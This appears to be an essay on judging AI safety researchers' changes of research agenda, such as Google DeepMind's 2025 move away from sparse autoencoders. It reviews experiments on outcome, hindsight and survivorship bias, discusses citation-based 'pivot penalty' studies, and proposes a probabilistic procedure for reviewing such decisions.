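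Ngo wants individuals to say which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit publicly when those beliefs turn out to be false. For example, the strongest version of the argument about sudden jumps assumed that the supply of computer chips would be hard to increase and would therefore limit later progress. Ngo replies that investment in AI has since become enormous, and that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility of AI improving itself through software alone. Someone who relied on that limit to justify their job should be able to say whether they still do and, if not, give another reason for keeping the job.

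The Anthropic researcher suggested checking his own motives by asking himself how he would feel about publishing his results. If he wanted every AI developer to have them, he probably wasn't working mainly to give Anthropic an advantage. He admitted that he had been publishing less, which was "maybe a bad sign", though some of the work was routine or involved company secrets. His check can reveal loyalty to an employer, but a researcher who would happily publish everything could still have chosen her subject because her friends were working on it.

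A funder could learn more by offering experienced researchers the same salary, for the same number of years, to work on either theory or experiments. If many moved to theory, concerns about pay and job security had probably been keeping them out. If hardly any did, most researchers might think experiments are more valuable, or they might not want to leave their colleagues.

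## Judging a change of agenda after the result is known

A critic who knows that an agenda failed will find it hard to be fair to the researchers who joined it. Outcome bias means giving a result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence about that decision. Suppose a researcher leaves debate for AI control after a series of careful experiments, and control then fails. A critic who calls her careless only because control failed is showing outcome bias.

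He would be showing hindsight bias if he overestimated how predictable the failure was. For example, he might say anyone could have seen it coming, even though he thought control was promising at the time. Someone who correctly remembers that the odds were even avoids hindsight bias, but can still make the first mistake by marking her down because she lost.

The sample suffers from survivorship bias. A critic sees only the changes of agenda that left a record, and may assume that the unrecorded ones turned out the same way.

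### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students' average rating of this decision was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

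Success raised the rating by 0.70 on average across the matched cases. The students knew the risks in both versions, so hindsight bias about the odds can't easily explain the gap. Each student rated both versions of a case at separate points. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

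A later experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had extra information. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated a decision to gamble about ten points higher when the gamble won than when it lost. They rated a decision to turn down a gamble about five points higher when it would have lost than when it would have won. A researcher who changes agenda can likewise expect people to judge her by what happens to both the agenda she left and the one she joined.

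The last experiment is the closest to a change of agenda. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine sharing the winnings of another student, who drew cards from two decks. A red card won them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching made sense if the first card was black, because that suggested the mystery deck was short of reds, but not if it was red. So a student who lost both times had made a better decision than one who won both times. Participants still preferred the winner. Of those whose willingness to let the student choose for them changed, 13 out of 14 became more willing after two wins, and 12 out of 15 became less willing after two losses.

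These were small samples of students, but the main finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered study, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart operation scenario to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was about 1.1 standard deviations when the doctor made the decision and 0.8 when the patient did.

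Most people in the replication thought that results should count. Only 44 said they shouldn't, and even they showed the bias. The study used a single scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing how it ended, so the study can't show whether people praise success too much, blame failure too much, or both.

People may also change their plans because of results that tell them little. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. A research team that drops an agenda after one unlucky experiment may be doing the same thing.

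### Experiments on hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account concerned the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students weren't told how it ended. The others were each told that one of the four outcomes had happened, and for most of them this was false.

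Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 of these comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An agenda's outcome could similarly change which parts of its early record people remember. If SAEs disappoint, people may remember the components that made no sense rather than the ones that did, and the reverse if SAEs succeed.

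Fischhoff then told another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still overestimated what they would have known. A critic therefore can't correct for hindsight bias just by deciding to ignore the result. Fischhoff accepts that some of the change in people's estimates could be real learning. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after seeing them win again. But most of his students had read false endings, so they can't have learned much about the real war.

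Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt with 890 participants and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other experiments over fifty years, so the failures cast more doubt on Fischhoff's exact numbers than on the existence of the bias.

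### Changes that leave no record

Survivorship bias can mislead even a critic who judges each case perfectly. Suppose 40 researchers leave popular agendas for obscure ones, and 8 of them succeed. All 8 write about it, but only 4 of the 32 who failed do. A critic who reads the 12 accounts will see 8 successes and conclude that such moves work two-thirds of the time, when only a fifth of them did.

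Researchers who stay where they are leave even less behind, because people rarely announce that they considered a new agenda and decided against it.

### When a result is evidence about the decision

A serious objection is that the participants in these experiments knew everything the decision-maker knew, but outsiders seldom know everything a researcher knew when she changed agendas. If her reasons are hidden, good results are some evidence that those reasons were good. Baron and Hershey agree, pointing out that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

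How much a result reveals depends on how often good and bad decisions lead to it. Call a decision sound if the evidence available at the time justified it. Suppose sound changes of agenda succeed 30% of the time and unsound ones 20%, because alignment is hard and most work fails either way. If an observer starts with even odds that a particular change was sound, its chance of having been sound is:

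After a success: 0.50 × 0.30 ÷ (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.60

After a failure: 0.50 × 0.70 ÷ (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.47

The failure should hardly change our judgment of the decision, since either kind of decision was likely to end in failure. The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't justify how confidently people judge a single change.

A result deserves more weight when sound decisions succeed much more often than unsound ones. If sound decisions succeeded 80% of the time and unsound ones 10%, a success would raise the chance that a decision was sound from 50% to 89%, and a failure would lower it to 18%. The gap may be this large for decisions about what to try this week, because a competent researcher can usually tell whether an experiment will run. For decisions about which agenda will make a future AI system safe, the rates are probably much closer to 30% and 20%.

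A long record also helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group's decisions are generally sound, and the group has made 20 of them. If the decisions were sound, about six should succeed, and if they were unsound, about four. Because a group that made unsound decisions could easily get six successes, that result would raise the funder's estimate to only 64%. Eight successes would raise it to 84%.

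This calculation also works only if the results are independent. If all 20 decisions were to hire people for the same agenda, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the funder will learn little more than she would from one decision.

A result is less informative when the reasons for a change of agenda are public, as they were for Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs, than when they are private, as they were for MIRI's 2017 project.

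### How a result becomes a label

People often describe a decision in words that they could only have chosen after learning the result.

| | The agenda she chose succeeds | The agenda she chose fails |
|---|---|---|
| **She left for a new agenda** | Foresight | Following a fad |
| **She stayed with the old one** | Conviction | Stubbornness |

All four labels sound like descriptions of a researcher's character or reasoning, but someone can apply them knowing only what she did and how it turned out. Nadia and Felix, the two imaginary researchers who moved to AI control in the same month, would always get the same label. Both would be called foresighted if control succeeded and followers of a fad if it failed. Nadia moved because of her experiment and Felix because of a famous laboratory, but control's later success or failure can't show who had which reason. Everyone who joins an agenda shares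 its result, so the result is nearly useless for telling evidence-driven pivots from fashion-driven switching.

Credit for a good forecast can also spread to decisions that the forecast doesn't support. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that hindsight has vindicated Paul Christiano's argument that AI would advance much more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky originally predicted. Christiano deserves credit for that prediction, but he worked at OpenAI, and Ngo thinks people also took his correct predictions as evidence for the company's research directions and its whole strategy.

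Ngo himself relies on results when he argues that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. He is right to look for a pattern instead of a single failure. But the results in his account overlap a good deal, so they provide fewer independent tests of anyone's judgement than the length of the story suggests. He says ChatGPT inherited ideas and much of its code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that let a model browse the web, and he discusses many of the same people at several points.

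### Why citations are a poor measure of success

A critic might count citations to avoid arguing about what counts as success. The best-known study of this kind is *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025), a team led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones analysed 1.7 million US patents and more than 25 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in each paper with those the scientist had cited before.

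Papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers that moved furthest from it. Wang and Jones's team found a similar pattern in patents, across nearly all scientific fields, at every career stage, and when comparing papers by the same person.

This mostly shows that newcomers get fewer citations, not that researchers should avoid changing agenda. Wang told Physics World that changing direction seems to be a disadvantage "at least initially", so some moves may turn out well after a poor start. A scientist may also have good reason to accept the disadvantage. If her old agenda has stopped working, her new papers should be compared with the ones she would have written by staying, which nobody can count.

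Citations also measure attention, which is what a fashionable researcher follows. A paper cited by one in twenty researchers on an agenda of 100 gets five citations. On an agenda of ten, a paper cited by one in five gets only two, even though each researcher was four times as likely to cite it. Judging changes of agenda by citations would therefore reward researchers for joining crowded agendas.

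The team's analysis of the pandemic shows both effects. In 2020, papers about COVID-19 had more impact than other papers on average, but the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, the less impact they had. A scientist who came to the subject from a distant field could gain citations from its popularity and lose them because she was new to it, so her citation total wouldn't show whether the move was wise.

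In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or journals' changing preferences might explain part of the pivot penalty.

*Become a better you* (2021) seems to find the opposite. It compared scientists' early papers with their late ones and found that those who had changed direction more tended to have a larger increase in citations. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because this study compared stretches of a career and the other compared single papers. Survivorship may also have inflated the switchers' gains, since a scientist who changed direction, failed and stopped publishing has no late papers to compare.

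It is also unclear whether switching topics leads to poor results or poor results lead to switching. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that highly productive scientists switch less than others in the first twelve years of their careers and more than others later. It suggests that some young scientists switch because their topic is too hard to make progress on, in which case the poor results came before the switch.

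The penalty appears even at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who change discipline are at a disadvantage in PhD admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, so part of it probably comes from evaluators' doubts about outsiders. Those doubts may have some basis, because the applicants who changed discipline and were admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Someone who leaves interpretability for AI control makes a much smaller move than a physicist who becomes a biologist, and may face a smaller penalty.

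### What later results can say about the 2025 pivot

Google DeepMind's decision to do less work on SAEs is a good test of these ideas because interpretability research has continued, and readers may be tempted to judge the team by each new result. A reader can rate the decision on Baron and Hershey's scale from 3 to −3, using only what the team knew in 2025. She can then imagine reading that researchers had used SAEs to identify a dangerous model that every simpler method had passed as safe, and rate the decision again. If her rating falls, she should be able to say what she learned from the news about the team's reasoning.

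The news might reveal very little, because Smith and colleagues doubted only that SAEs would transform interpretability and expected them to remain useful for exploration. They also said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. How much a discovery reveals would therefore depend heavily on what it was.

| A later discovery | What it would show about the methods | What it would show about the decision |
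|---|---|---|
| SAEs reveal an unexpected fault in a model | They are useful for exploration | Slightly in the team's favour, since it predicted this |
| A new kind of SAE beats linear probes on the team's own task | The flaw was fixable | Little, unless the fix was easy to foresee |
| The team's test contained an error, and its original SAEs had really won | The evidence was wrong | A lot, if a routine check would have found the error |
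| SAEs keep losing to simpler methods | The team's doubts were right | Slightly in its favour, though a careless team could have got this right too |
| Someone fully reverse-engineers a large model | The ambitious agenda was more promising than the team thought | Almost nothing about SAEs, and a little about the wider pivot |

The main question about any such discovery is whether the team could have made it in 2025 with reasonable effort. The team could have found an error in the test, but it could not have known about a method invented a year later, just as no chemist in 1860 could have known that atoms of the same element can differ in weight.

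Success for ambitious interpretability would be the hardest result to interpret. Baron and Hershey's participants judged people more harshly for turning down a gamble that would have won, and the Google DeepMind team's decision to leave would look similar. But Google DeepMind thought others should continue with reverse-engineering as one of several bets, so it didn't predict that they would fail. Their success also wouldn't show that the team should have stayed. If Leo Gao's group at OpenAI succeeds first, judging the decision would require knowing how much sooner the group would have succeeded with the team's help, and the discovery wouldn't be evidence of that.

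A researcher choosing what to work on now should give the same news much more weight. If a new kind of SAE clearly beats linear probes, she should take SAEs more seriously, whether or not the team was right to set them aside in 2025.

### A procedure for reviewing a change

Baron and Hershey advise re-analysing a bad result from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so a reviewer needs to consider the result as late as possible in the re-analysis.

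1. **Fix the date of the decision.** This is when the researcher committed herself, which is usually before the announcement.
2. **Collect only what existed by then.** Results, drafts, applications and messages are better than memories. Ngo reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and discovered that he had voted strongly against it, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. An interview about his past views might never have turned that up.
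3. **Separate what she knew from what she could have found out.** She isn't to blame for missing a private result at another laboratory, but she may be for skipping a check that would have taken an afternoon.
4. **Look for others who faced the same choice.** They should include people who stayed and people whose new agenda went nowhere.
5. **Judge the decision without the result.** The best reviewer is someone who doesn't know how the agenda turned out, such as a researcher from another field who reads the file with the names removed. If everybody knows, the reviewer should begin with the researcher's intentions. Aiyer and colleagues cite work in which people showed less outcome bias after their attention was drawn to what the decision-maker had intended.
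6. **Write the verdict down as a probability.** Otherwise the reviewer can adjust it later without noticing.
7. **Add the result.** The reviewer estimates how often a sound decision and an unsound one would have led to it, and revises the probability once.

Suppose a reviewer reads the 2025 evidence on SAEs and puts the chance that the team's decision was sound at 80%. She thinks SAEs would make a surprising comeback within two years 15% of the time if the decision was sound and 25% of the time if it wasn't. A comeback should then lower her 80% to about 71%, and two years without one should raise it to about 82%. If she finds herself at 30% after a comeback, she should go back to the 2025 evidence and look for something that would justify such a large change, such as a sign that the team skipped a check it should have run. If she finds nothing, she should return to 71%.
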